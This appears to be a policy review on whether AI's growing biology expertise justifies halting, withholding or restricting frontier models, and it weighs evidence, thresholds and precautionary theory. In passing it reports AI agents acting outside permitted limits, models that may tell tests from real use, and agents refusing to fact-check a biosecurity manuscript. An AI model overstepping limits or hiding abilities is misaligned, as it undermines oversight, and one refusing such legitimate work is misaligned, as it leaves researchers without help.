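# AI and the expertise needed for dangerous biology: do capability trends justify a precautionary stop?

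## Background: expertise, uplift and the kinds of precautionary stop

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have become steadily better at technical work in biology. Much of that work serves research and medicine, but some of it could also help a person make a biological weapon. AI companies worry most about novices, people with little or no laboratory training in the field, who might use a good enough model to do dangerous work that once took an expert. If models are approaching that level, companies and governments must choose between acting on the trend and waiting for proof. The strongest way to act on the trend is a precautionary stop, which means halting training, withholding release or withdrawing a model before anyone has observed harm from it.

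### Expertise as a barrier

Biosecurity policy has long assumed that few people can do the dangerous work. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that several participants at a 2025 roundtable noted that many risk frameworks implicitly assume only a small set of well-resourced people and institutions have high-consequence abilities. Besides expertise, an attacker needs materials, equipment and persistence. But Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, argues in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that cheaper and more standardised supplies have lowered some of the material barriers. If so, expertise is now a relatively more important barrier.

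Some know-how is written down in papers, textbooks and manuals, and a model trained on them can find it, explain it and tell reliable information from misleading information. The rest is tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to write down and that people learn by doing and from mentors. Anthropic's examples include the visual cues an experienced scientist uses to judge how a reaction is going, and the received wisdom that written protocols leave out.

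Much of the later argument depends on how high a barrier tacit knowledge is. If lacking it stops nearly every novice, better written answers add little danger. The danger is greater if the barrier is lower than people have supposed, or if a model can make up for some of the missing knowledge by answering questions while the work is going wrong, which a web page cannot do. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic, cites the performance of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that outscored 94% of domain experts on virology troubleshooting questions. The post interprets this as a leap from providing information to providing tacit, hands-on knowledge. The score doesn't establish that, because a written question can only test the part of a skill that its author managed to put into words, and the test didn't measure whether a beginner could act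 on the answer.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the internet alone. Even a very knowledgeable model can give little uplift, either because the internet already offers the same help or because users cannot put the model's help into practice.

Reports often give uplift as a ratio, which means little without the starting rate. In a hypothetical example, 1% of novices complete a difficult task with the internet alone, and 2% complete it with a model. The model doubles their success rate, but so does a model that raises the rate from 40% to 80%. Among 1,000 people who try, the first model adds 10 successes and the second adds 400.

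The starting rate also limits what an experiment can detect. With 100 people in each group and true success rates of 1% and 2%, the model group would do no better than the internet group in about four experiments out of ten, purely by chance. With true rates of 40% and 80%, that would almost never happen. An experiment on a very hard task can therefore easily miss a real doubling. A small absolute gain can still be dangerous, because the danger also depends on how many people try and how much damage one success would do.

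The baseline of "the internet alone" also changes over time. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes the problems with updating the baseline and with fixing it, but leaves open which is better. If testers compare each new model with whatever is available that year, including older AI models, each step may look small while the total help keeps growing. Fixing the baseline at a past year avoids this, but the comparison then matches a real attacker's options less and less.

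### The ladder of evidence

Evidence on uplift comes from benchmarks, computer-based tasks with human users, laboratory trials and observed misuse. Each is closer to the event people fear than the one before it, and generally slower or harder to obtain.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or computer tasks on which testers score models. Nearly all trend lines come from benchmarks because they cost little to run and testers can repeat them on every new model. A benchmark can show that a model matches specialists' knowledge, but not what happens when a person tries to use that knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. High scores often overstate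 practical usefulness because benchmarks leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. But models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a reassuring result may hide an ability. Benchmarks can also become saturated, which means that models score so high that the test no longer tells them apart.

Computer-based tasks can test how much a model helps a human user. In the trials that Anthropic described in 2025, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for a hypothetical weapons project. One group had basic internet resources. The other also had Claude without its safeguards, which are the refusals, filters, access checks and security that keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. Biodefence experts then graded the plans against a detailed rubric. A trial like this can show whether people get useful help from a model beyond what a search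 engine would have given them. But a plan that is good on paper may fail in practice. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and the attacker's persistence.

Laboratory trials make the same comparison for hands-on work, using harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. Apart from actual misuse, they are the only test of whether advice leads to competent laboratory work. But they are small and slow. A pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024 had eight participants and fairly basic tasks. Results also become outdated quickly. One participant at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable observed that research shaping policy in 2025 had been published in 2024 and had used models from 2022. A finding of no uplift therefore applies to the model tested, but may not apply to models available when the paper is published. Uplift on a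 harmless task is also still some way from the ability to produce a finished weapon.

Observed misuse would be the most direct evidence, though investigators would still have to work out how much the model had contributed. A lack of observed misuse is much harder to interpret. It may mean that nobody has tried, safeguards worked, attackers failed for unrelated reasons, or nobody noticed. Waiting for observed misuse means giving up on precaution, because a precautionary stop must by definition rest on the three weaker kinds of evidence.

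Nobody has settled how much of the weaker evidence is enough. The Frontier Model Forum recommends judging on several evaluations together but concedes that the right combination remains unclear. The Federation of American Scientists warns against overconfidence in either direction, because impressive output may not translate into real-world ability and today's bottlenecks may not last.

### CB-1 and CB-2

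Developers turn this evidence into decisions using capability thresholds, which are preset levels of ability at which a company says it will add protections or stop. Two of Anthropic's thresholds are used as reference points below. Their current wording is in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July.

CB-1 covers known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and use such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

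CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model crosses this threshold when it can do the job of the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic has in mind a well-funded team with recent PhDs from leading programmes, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists in the world. The weapons could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. According to its version history, Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026. Older documents use the labels CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 for earlier thresholds with different wording, so judgments from different years do not always refer to the same threshold. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its Claude Mythos 5.1 had passed CB-1 but not CB-2.

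OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the models of Google DeepMind, draw their lines in nearby places.

| Level | What a model must be able to do | What the company then requires | Nearest Anthropic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give novices with a basic relevant background meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Safeguards before outside release; stronger security | CB-1 |
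| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, connected to equipment, complete the whole production cycle of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security | CB-2 |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Give people with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale, against a baseline without generative AI | A reasoned safety case and a finding of acceptable remaining risk before outside release | CB-1 |
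| Google, CBRN tracked level | Give the same people uplift that creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm | A finding of acceptable remaining risk before outside release | None; lower than CB-1 |

The companies' levels match only loosely. Anthropic and OpenAI sort users mainly by training, while Google sorts them by resources and has no separate level for novel weapons. A model could reach OpenAI's Critical level without reaching CB-2 by automating work on a known threat. None of the companies quantifies its threshold, and as the Frontier Model Forum points out, each developer must decide how much uplift counts as "significant" or "meaningful".

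### Four things called a stop

The demand to "stop" can mean at least four different measures, and an argument for one may do nothing for another.

Halting training prevents the ability from developing. OpenAI calls for this at its Critical level, and Anthropic has said that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. Halting training is the most thorough measure but also the bluntest, because every other field loses the general-purpose model too.

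A developer that withholds release has built the model but keeps it from the public. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic strictly limited distribution of Claude Mythos Preview from early April 2026. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The remaining dangers are theft of the model and misuse by people with access.

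A developer can also withdraw a model after release. According to a third-party archive, Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, users lost access to Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Claude Fable 5, on 12 June 2026, following a US government directive on export controls. Axios had reported their launch three days earlier. The archive gives no biological reason for the suspension. The episode shows that a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can do this with an open-weight model, because downloaded copies stay in circulation.

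The mildest measure keeps the model on sale but restricts who may use its biology abilities. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Axios reported that certain biology requests were sent to a less capable model. This kind of restriction doesn't affect users in other fields, but it burdens legitimate biologists, and its protection depends on how well the safeguards work.

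### The evidence dilemma

All four measures require a choice about timing. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" because AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious damage. The review recommends no policy. On biology, it reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices, and that the strength of the remaining material barriers is still hard to assess.

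There are three competing views on when to act. One is that developers should stop before any harm appears, because a biological disaster could be vast and a released model may be impossible to take back. Another is that they should wait until someone has demonstrated the danger, because the available tests differ too much from real weapons work to justify a stop. The third is that developers and governments should agree in advance on triggers, which are observable findings tied to specific actions, and take those actions when a trigger is met.

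They disagree on four questions. The first is whether anyone can forecast a dangerous ability from benchmark trends and scaling laws, which are fitted curves relating a model's error to its size and the computing power and data used to train it. The second is whether AI already lowers the expertise that people need in practice, as opposed to on paper. The third is whether clear evidence of danger would arrive in time to act on it. Fourth, even someone convinced of the danger may doubt that a stop would reduce it without sacrificing too much, given what rival developers might do and what other protective measures might achieve.

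## The case for stopping before harm is observed

The case for stopping early begins with the fact that models keep getting better at technical biology, and nobody has shown that they will level off at a safe point. Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft and now funds global health work, writes in *My open letter to Congress about AI* (2026) that AI will soon be substantially better than people at most tasks, with "no limit to how much better it can become".

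Better answers could enable more people to do harm, which the Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, considers the most immediate misuse risk. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary on a virology test from the Center for AI Safety and the biosecurity group SecureBio, argues that risk depends on how many people have the skills, whether any of them means harm, and how severe the result would be. The few hundred virologists trained in top programmes have not wanted to start a pandemic, but if models gave hundreds of millions of people the same skills, the commentary argues, the probability of a deliberate release would grow by orders of magnitude.

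That last step assumes too much, because a user with access to expert answers is not yet an expert. But the argument holds even if only a tiny fraction of users could turn the answers into real skill. One in 10,000 of 100 million users would still be 10,000 newly capable people, many times the original few hundred.

The harm could also be vast and irreversible. An infectious disease can spread from one release to every country. In September 2026 Bill Gates said that AI was powerful enough to drive events that cause a billion deaths, though he thought it "pretty hard to get to 100%" (Scribner, 2026, *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*). His figure is a judgement about what is possible, not how likely it is. A developer may also take an irreversible step long before any outbreak by publishing an open-weight model.

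The argument also assumes that the first clear proof of danger could be the harm itself. At a *Financial Times* summit in November, Gates asked how many terrible incidents it would take for the White House to change its position, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *盖茨批评特朗普政府* (2026). According to AI Frontiers, developers need months to build and test good filters, so if they start only after the threat is proved, the model will be in public use without those filters.

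Supporters conclude that the burden of proof falls on those who want to continue. This doesn't follow from the premises alone, because all of them could be true while the risk was tiny. The argument also needs the claim that developers could resume after an unnecessary stop, with some months of progress lost, while nobody could undo a mistaken decision to continue.

### Who wants a stop, and which kind

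Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, makes one of the broadest demands, which covers both halting training and withholding release. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report* but speaks for himself here. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he said that companies should have to convince outside experts that their systems are "safe to train and safe to deploy". He wants governments to license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Two weeks later, he put the standard more bluntly in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026): "We need to slow down. No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." At the start of the year, he had told Transformer in the interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that AI was advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks.

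Biology is only part of his case. He listed catastrophic misuse, for example by terrorists, first among three global threats, but devoted much more of the speech to AI agents that had acted against instructions. The pause campaigns have a similar emphasis. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for at least six months. A later statement, which Bengio signed, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* lists loss of control, economic upheaval, threats to civil liberties and extinction among the signatories' reasons. *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that David Krueger, a Montreal-based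 AI researcher, thinks even a slowdown would not be enough.

Gates talks far more about biology but asks for less. He used to want technology to move "as fast as possible", but says of AI that "my feelings are different", as Stan (2026) reported in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*. He said in September that the ability to empower a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions "exists today", in an interview that Osmonbekov (2026) described in *'A billion deaths'*. He did not ask for a halt to training, but wants developers to build in monitoring, safeguards and records that authorities can inspect. Open models could remain free, but only on platforms where governments can check that the safeguards are still there, according to Constantin (2026) in *'The most dangerous thing'*. In the same interview he complained that Anthropic had made the filters on its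 Mythos and Fable models too strict, so people asking about cancer got a smaller model.

In his December letter to the US Congress, Bill Gates also proposed requiring companies to give the government safety evaluations before they release their strongest models. Above a certain level of ability, he would restrict open release, which lets users remove a model's safeguards, according to 凤凰网's *比尔·盖茨致信美国国会* (2026).

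Gates describes a greater present danger than the developers do. He told Ezra Klein that AI had crossed the "bio threshold" early in 2026, and that small groups could now design new pathogens, which used to take a nation state. That ability is close to Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. In September, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5.1 model had not passed CB-2. The company could be wrong, and it has a commercial interest in the answer, but it ran tests on the model, while Gates was giving his opinion.

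AI Frontiers also proposes much less than a training halt. It recommends two tiers of access, with filters on by default and a vetting process through which legitimate researchers can have them removed. Expert-level virology agents, which could carry out steps on a user's behalf, should not be easily available to anyone the developer has not vetted.

The people who would halt training mostly fear losing control of AI, while those who speak mainly about biology want limits on release and access. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026. Osmonbekov reports that they paused each time because AI agents had acted outside their permitted limits, a problem unrelated to biology.

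### The precautionary principle

The idea that people should act against a grave threat before they have proof is much older than this debate. Governments first adopted it worldwide in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, governments facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. GDRC's commentary *The Rio Declaration* identifies anticipation as the central element.

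Principle 15 is weaker than its reputation suggests. It rules out only one excuse for delay, the lack of full scientific certainty. As New World Encyclopedia's *Precautionary principle* points out, the word "cost-effective" also lets governments consider what a measure costs, so someone could fully accept the principle and still oppose a stop as too expensive.

The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and activists wrote at a 1998 meeting in Wisconsin, goes further. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent instead of the public. Bengio's demand at the Security Council has the same structure, with "independent experts" as the judges.

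The Wingspread Statement doesn't specify how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, or which measures are appropriate. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) reports that critics find current formulations of the principle too vague to guide decisions. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, even Daniel Steel, who defends the principle, calls it notoriously difficult to define.

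Two later versions try to fill the gaps. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed one for catastrophic harm in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under his version, regulators should give special attention to a catastrophic worst case even when they cannot estimate its probability reliably. At a minimum, they should give a small chance of an enormous loss its full expected value, because people tend to ignore unlikely disasters. They may also spend more than that value on prevention, as people do when they buy insurance, because a catastrophe causes social and economic losses beyond its direct toll. But they should still weigh the burdens of each precaution and any new risks it creates.

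The philosopher Stephen Gardiner took a different route in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is absurd, since nobody who followed it would ever cross a road. Gardiner, building on John Rawls, therefore limits it to situations that meet four conditions:

- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, or good reason to distrust the ones they have.
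- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic threats, which excludes anything merely imaginable.

### Do AI and biology meet Gardiner's conditions?

The lack of reliable probabilities is the easiest to establish, because nobody has a tested method for estimating the chance that a given model leads to a biological catastrophe. The nearest substitute is expert opinion. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists, 70% of whom believed that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. This isn't a probability of catastrophe, because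 a "meaningful" increase in a very small risk may still leave it very small.

The survey is more useful for judging whether the threat is realistic. A threat that most of a large group of specialists take seriously is hard to dismiss, and Anthropic's own finding that a model has passed CB-1 supports their view. But CB-1 covers only known weapons. The billion deaths that Gates describes would probably take something worse, and there is much less evidence that current models can help a small group create it.

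A severe pandemic would be unacceptable, but maximin favours stopping only if the worst case of stopping is better than the worst case of going ahead. Opponents of a stop deny that it is. They can point to a hostile state that gains a decisive lead, or to a natural pandemic that arrives before the drugs and vaccines that AI would have helped to make. If those outcomes are realistic too, every option has an unacceptable worst case, and Gardiner's principle does not clearly support any of them.

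The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, and whether a stop meets it depends heavily on the kind of stop. A training halt would delay a general-purpose model for everyone, including people whose treatment may depend on faster drug research, and it is hard to claim that society cares little about that. Restricting a narrow set of virology questions would leave nearly all of the benefits in place, so society would gain little by lifting the restriction. Gardiner's conditions therefore support restricted access much better than they support a training halt. Withholding an open-weight release falls in between, because most users could still reach the same model on its developer's servers.

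### The value of keeping options open

A second line of theory reaches a similar conclusion without giving special weight to the worst case. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. Because development cannot be undone, waiting lets the developer learn more about what the land is worth wild or developed before making a permanent choice.

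In a simplified version, let V be the unknown net value of going ahead, which may be positive or negative. Going ahead now is worth the average of V over all the possibilities. If waiting reveals V, the decision-maker can go ahead when V is positive and refrain when it is negative, so waiting is worth the same average with every negative value replaced by zero. Ignoring any losses from delay, waiting is never worth less than going ahead now, and it is worth more whenever V might turn out negative. Going ahead irreversibly gives up this difference, which economists call quasi-option value. Even someone who is indifferent to risk should count it.

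The argument for stopping before harm is observed applies closely to publishing an open-weight model, because the developer can't switch it off afterward. The argument is weaker for a model that the developer can still switch off if evidence of harm appears, though switching it off can't undo what someone has already done with it.

Arrow and Fisher's reasoning also implies that waiting has this extra value only if somebody learns something in the meantime. A pause with no testing programme ends with the same uncertainty it began with. Delay also causes irreversible harm when a patient dies waiting for a drug.

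### A break-even example

A simple calculation shows how large a loss from a stop could be reasonable to accept. All the figures that follow are invented. Suppose a new model is dangerous with probability p. If it is dangerous and people can use it, there is a chance h each month that it leads to a catastrophe with a loss of H. A decisive test takes m months, and a stop causes a loss of C each month. The developer can release the model now and withdraw it if the test shows it is dangerous, or hold it back until the test is finished.

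The chance of getting through m months without a catastrophe, if the model is dangerous, is (1 − h)^m. Holding the model back during the test is therefore better if

p × (1 − (1 − h)^m) × H > m × C.

If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous (p = 0.1), and a dangerous model has a 0.1% chance of leading to a catastrophe each month (h = 0.001), the chance of a catastrophe within six months (m = 6) is about 0.06%. It would be just under 0.6% if the model were known to be dangerous. A six-month stop that removed this risk would break even at a monthly cost (C) of about one ten-thousandth of the cost of the catastrophe (H). For a $10 trillion catastrophe, the stop is worthwhile at up to about $1 billion a month.

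When h is small, the break-even cost is close to p × h × H. The length of the test nearly cancels out, because a longer test exposes people to more risk but also makes the stop more expensive, so the case for stopping depends almost entirely on p and h.

| Chance that the model is dangerous (p) | Monthly chance of catastrophe if it is (h) | Break-even monthly cost as a share of H | The same if H is $10 trillion |
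|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | About 1/200 | $49 billion |
| 10% | 1% | About 1/1,000 | $9.8 billion |
| 10% | 0.1% | About 1/10,000 | $1 billion |
| 1% | 0.1% | About 1/100,000 | $100 million |
| 1% | 0.001% | About 1/10,000,000 | $1 million |

The highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of nearly 50,000, and nobody has measured either p or h. The absence of a catastrophe so far hardly narrows the range. Suppose Gates is right and models became dangerous early in 2026. The chance of ten months without a catastrophe would then be 99% if h were 0.1% a month, 90% if it were 1%, and about 35% if it were 10%.

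The break-even cost is much higher if the developer cannot withdraw the model. Suppose it publishes open weights and copies circulate for ten years. Waiting for the test then avoids ten years of exposure to a dangerous model instead of six months. With p = 0.1 and h = 0.001, the break-even cost rises 19-fold, to about 1/530 of H, or $19 billion a month. This assumes that no rival publishes an equally capable model and that defences don't improve over the decade. If a rival does publish one, much of the gain from waiting disappears, because h should include only the risk that this model adds.

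C also depends on the measure taken. It is far lower for blocking some biology questions for six months than for halting the training of a general-purpose model. Someone in the middle of the table could support the block but reject the halt, even if they agree with Bengio about how bad a catastrophe would be.

### Sunstein's objection

The best-known objection to strong precaution is that it forbids everything. Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that regulation creates risks too. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal, and a regulator that demands more drug trials may leave patients untreated. If the mere possibility of serious harm rules out an action, it also rules out both the precaution and doing nothing. He thinks people miss this because they look at only some of the risks. They notice dangers that come easily to mind, give losses more weight than missed gains,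 and overlook the side effects of a remedy.

The philosopher Neil Manson had made a similar point in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). If any possible catastrophe justifies a ban, however improbable, then a possible catastrophe caused by the ban is an equally good reason not to impose it. It is easy to describe ways that a ban on AI could lead to catastrophe.

The objection refutes "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" if we read that sentence literally. It is weaker against Bengio's demand that developers demonstrate safety to independent experts. That demand is workable if the experts can accept strong evidence instead of certainty, as regulators do when they approve drugs with known side effects. But the standard has to be achievable. Current tests can't reliably establish that a model is harmless, so a strict burden of proof could turn a temporary stop into an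 indefinite ban.

Gardiner replies that maximin applies only when his conditions hold, so his principle does not condemn every risky act, and a far-fetched story about the dangers of stopping doesn't count against acting on a realistic threat. Critics object that, with these conditions, the principle covers far fewer cases than advocates of strong precaution want. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that any single principle captures people's intuitions about caution, and argues that a handful of different precautionary practices do so better.

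Steel replies with two requirements. The first, consistency, is that the standard of evidence used to justify a precaution must also be applied to the precaution's own risks. If a regulator decides that a plausible mechanism for catastrophe is enough to justify a stop, it must also check whether the stop could cause a catastrophe through an equally plausible mechanism. If it could, the regulator cannot recommend the stop on that standard. It can try a stricter standard, which perhaps only one of the two threats would meet. The second requirement, efficiency, is to choose the precaution with the smallest downsides from those that meet the first.

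Steel's consistency requirement meets Sunstein's objection that precaution is incoherent, but whether it supports a training halt then depends on facts about rivals, defences and lost research that no principle can supply. Supporters of a halt must also satisfy his efficiency requirement. If vetting users or withholding the model weights would protect equally well against biological misuse, that requirement favours the less burdensome measure.

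## The case for waiting until danger is demonstrated

Opponents of an early stop reply that its supporters haven't shown that the danger exists. They argue that test scores measure what a model can answer, whereas making a weapon takes physical work and practical skill, and a chatbot can't provide that skill. Nobody knows of a biological attack that AI made possible, and experts have wrongly predicted biological disaster before. In the opponents' view, a government that stopped frontier development now would accept losses that are sure to happen, including slower medical research, to prevent a harm that has only been forecast.

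### An early sceptical review

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) is a careful early statement of this view. In it, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues found that both the existing accounts of how AI would raise biological risk and the methods for testing those accounts were inadequate.

The reviewers compared four studies of whether chatbots help people plan an attack. One had no comparison group that used only the internet. The research institute RAND ran a study with 45 participants and OpenAI ran one with 100, and neither found a statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, but did not publish enough for readers to tell whether the result was significant. The same contractor had worked on three of the four studies. The reviewers added that even a real gain in planning would affect only an early part of an attack, and that nobody had studied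 how much it would help with the later parts. They also judged that specialised AI tools for biological design posed limited risk, because the tools were unreliable and needed expert users.

Peppin and colleagues called biological harm from AI a future risk rather than an immediate threat, but wrote that dismissing it would be irresponsible. Their argument is weakest where they take the null results to suggest that chatbots did not meaningfully raise the risk, because trials this small can easily miss a real effect.

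The evidence is also dated. By the time Peppin and colleagues published the paper at a conference in June 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored most expert virologists on troubleshooting questions. SecureBio's dashboard of biology benchmarks, which covers nine companies and more than three years, shows frontier models scoring above the human-expert baselines and still improving. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks no longer reveal anything new about the models, but that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think most relevant to real-world risk. Anthropic, which reported minor uplift in 2024, judged in September 2026 that one of its models had passed CB-1. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that Anthropic has also disclosed five cases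 of users seeking harmful biological help, though these were requests to a chatbot rather than attacks.

It is therefore much harder to argue now that models lack the knowledge to be dangerous. The argument that knowledge alone isn't enough for a novice to complete laboratory work has held up better. In *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), Stephen Turner, who studies AI and biosecurity at the University of Virginia, compared two trials from February 2026. In the laboratory trial, run by the non-profit Active Site, AI did not significantly raise the share of novices who completed the whole workflow. Turner concluded that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones.

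### From a test score to a risk

Turner has since written a review of the field, which he describes in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). The review draws on hundreds of papers to examine what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. He has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years. He also experienced one drawback of caution. When he asked AI agents to check the manuscript's facts, nearly every model he tried refused because of the subject, so he had to check them by hand.

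People who build and study the tests share his concern about the gap. SecureBio, whose benchmarks all the frontier laboratories have used, wrote in its review of 2025 that the link between scores and real-world risk "remains an open question". Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examines the practices of eight AI companies and reports that public benchmarks saturate quickly, even those designed to capture practical skill.

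In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who want to complete a difficult biological project, only ten have the practical skill. Without AI, 100 of the group can work out a sound plan, and with AI 900 can. If planning ability and practical skill are unrelated, about one of the ten skilled people will succeed without AI and nine will succeed with it, so success is still rare but nine times as common.

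Now suppose that all ten skilled people could already plan the project, because they learned to plan and to do the work in the same training. The same ten then succeed with or without AI. The model's benchmark score would be the same in this case as in the first. Sceptics in effect assume the second case, in which the people who gain most from AI's advice would fail in the laboratory anyway. That assumption fails if AI also makes more people skilled.

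### What past weapons programmes lacked

The best evidence for the sceptics' view comes from past weapons programmes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and studied the records of several programmes. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) concluded that information and expertise did not guarantee success, because results also depended on a programme's organisation and management and on whether its staff could learn from one another. South Africa's programme and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo faced the same constraints as the large programmes. Secrecy added to the difficulty, because people hiding their work can't share knowledge freely. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book of the same title adds that even heavy spending rarely produced the expected results.

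She gave examples in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. American veterans told her that it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough. One Soviet institute received another's full documentation and still could not reproduce its work until the original team came to help. That failure bears directly on chatbots, which learn mostly from documents. Veterans also tended to tell her at first that a terrorist group would find the work easy, but they changed their minds when she asked them to go through it in detail.

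The political scientist Jacques Hymans largely agreed with her in a scholarly discussion of the book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). He dismissed the idea of a lone terrorist building a weapon of mass destruction in a basement as "a complete Hollywood fantasy", but he objected that the book never defines success. In 1979, years before the Soviet programme had what the book counts as a weapon, an accident at a Soviet facility might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. A programme can fail by an army's standards and still be capable of mass killing, so a record of failed programmes is less reassuring than it looks.

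The record also comes from a time before anyone could ask an AI for advice during the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted on the podcast that technology could capture tacit knowledge. Others think biosecurity experts rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments that depend on it may create false confidence. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that relying on attackers' inexperience is a weak security strategy. All of these, including hers, are expert judgements, and only trials with people can settle the question.

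Another sceptical argument is hard to reconcile with this one. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that people with the skill don't necessarily want to use it for harm. If so, a tool that gave malicious people the skill would remove part of the world's protection. Batalis also said that history contains fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks, which is too few to tell whether a lack of knowledge has stopped people.

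### Earlier false alarms

In 2008 a US commission on weapons of mass destruction predicted an attack by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon, but the attack never came. The physician Amesh Adalja recalls the prediction in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015) and admits he had presented the thinking behind it in countless lectures. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley sees a habit of going "from zero to 100" whenever a new technology appears. Commentators expected the gene-editing tool CRISPR to produce super-soldiers and new weapons, she said, but ten years later scientists were still learning how it worked.

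These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the earlier alarms concerned other technologies and forecasters also underestimate progress. Her interviewer pointed out that the International Energy Agency had kept expecting solar power to stop getting cheaper, and that many people had expected AI progress to peter out.

### Evidence before regulation

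Many sceptics conclude that governments should have evidence of harm before they impose costly rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples of this demand to criticise it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and several members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a 2024 state bill on AI safety, because it addressed harms that nobody had yet observed. Martin Casado, a venture capitalist, wanted no new rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors took the milder position that the evidence for a risk should meet a high standard before policymakers commit to a demanding policy.

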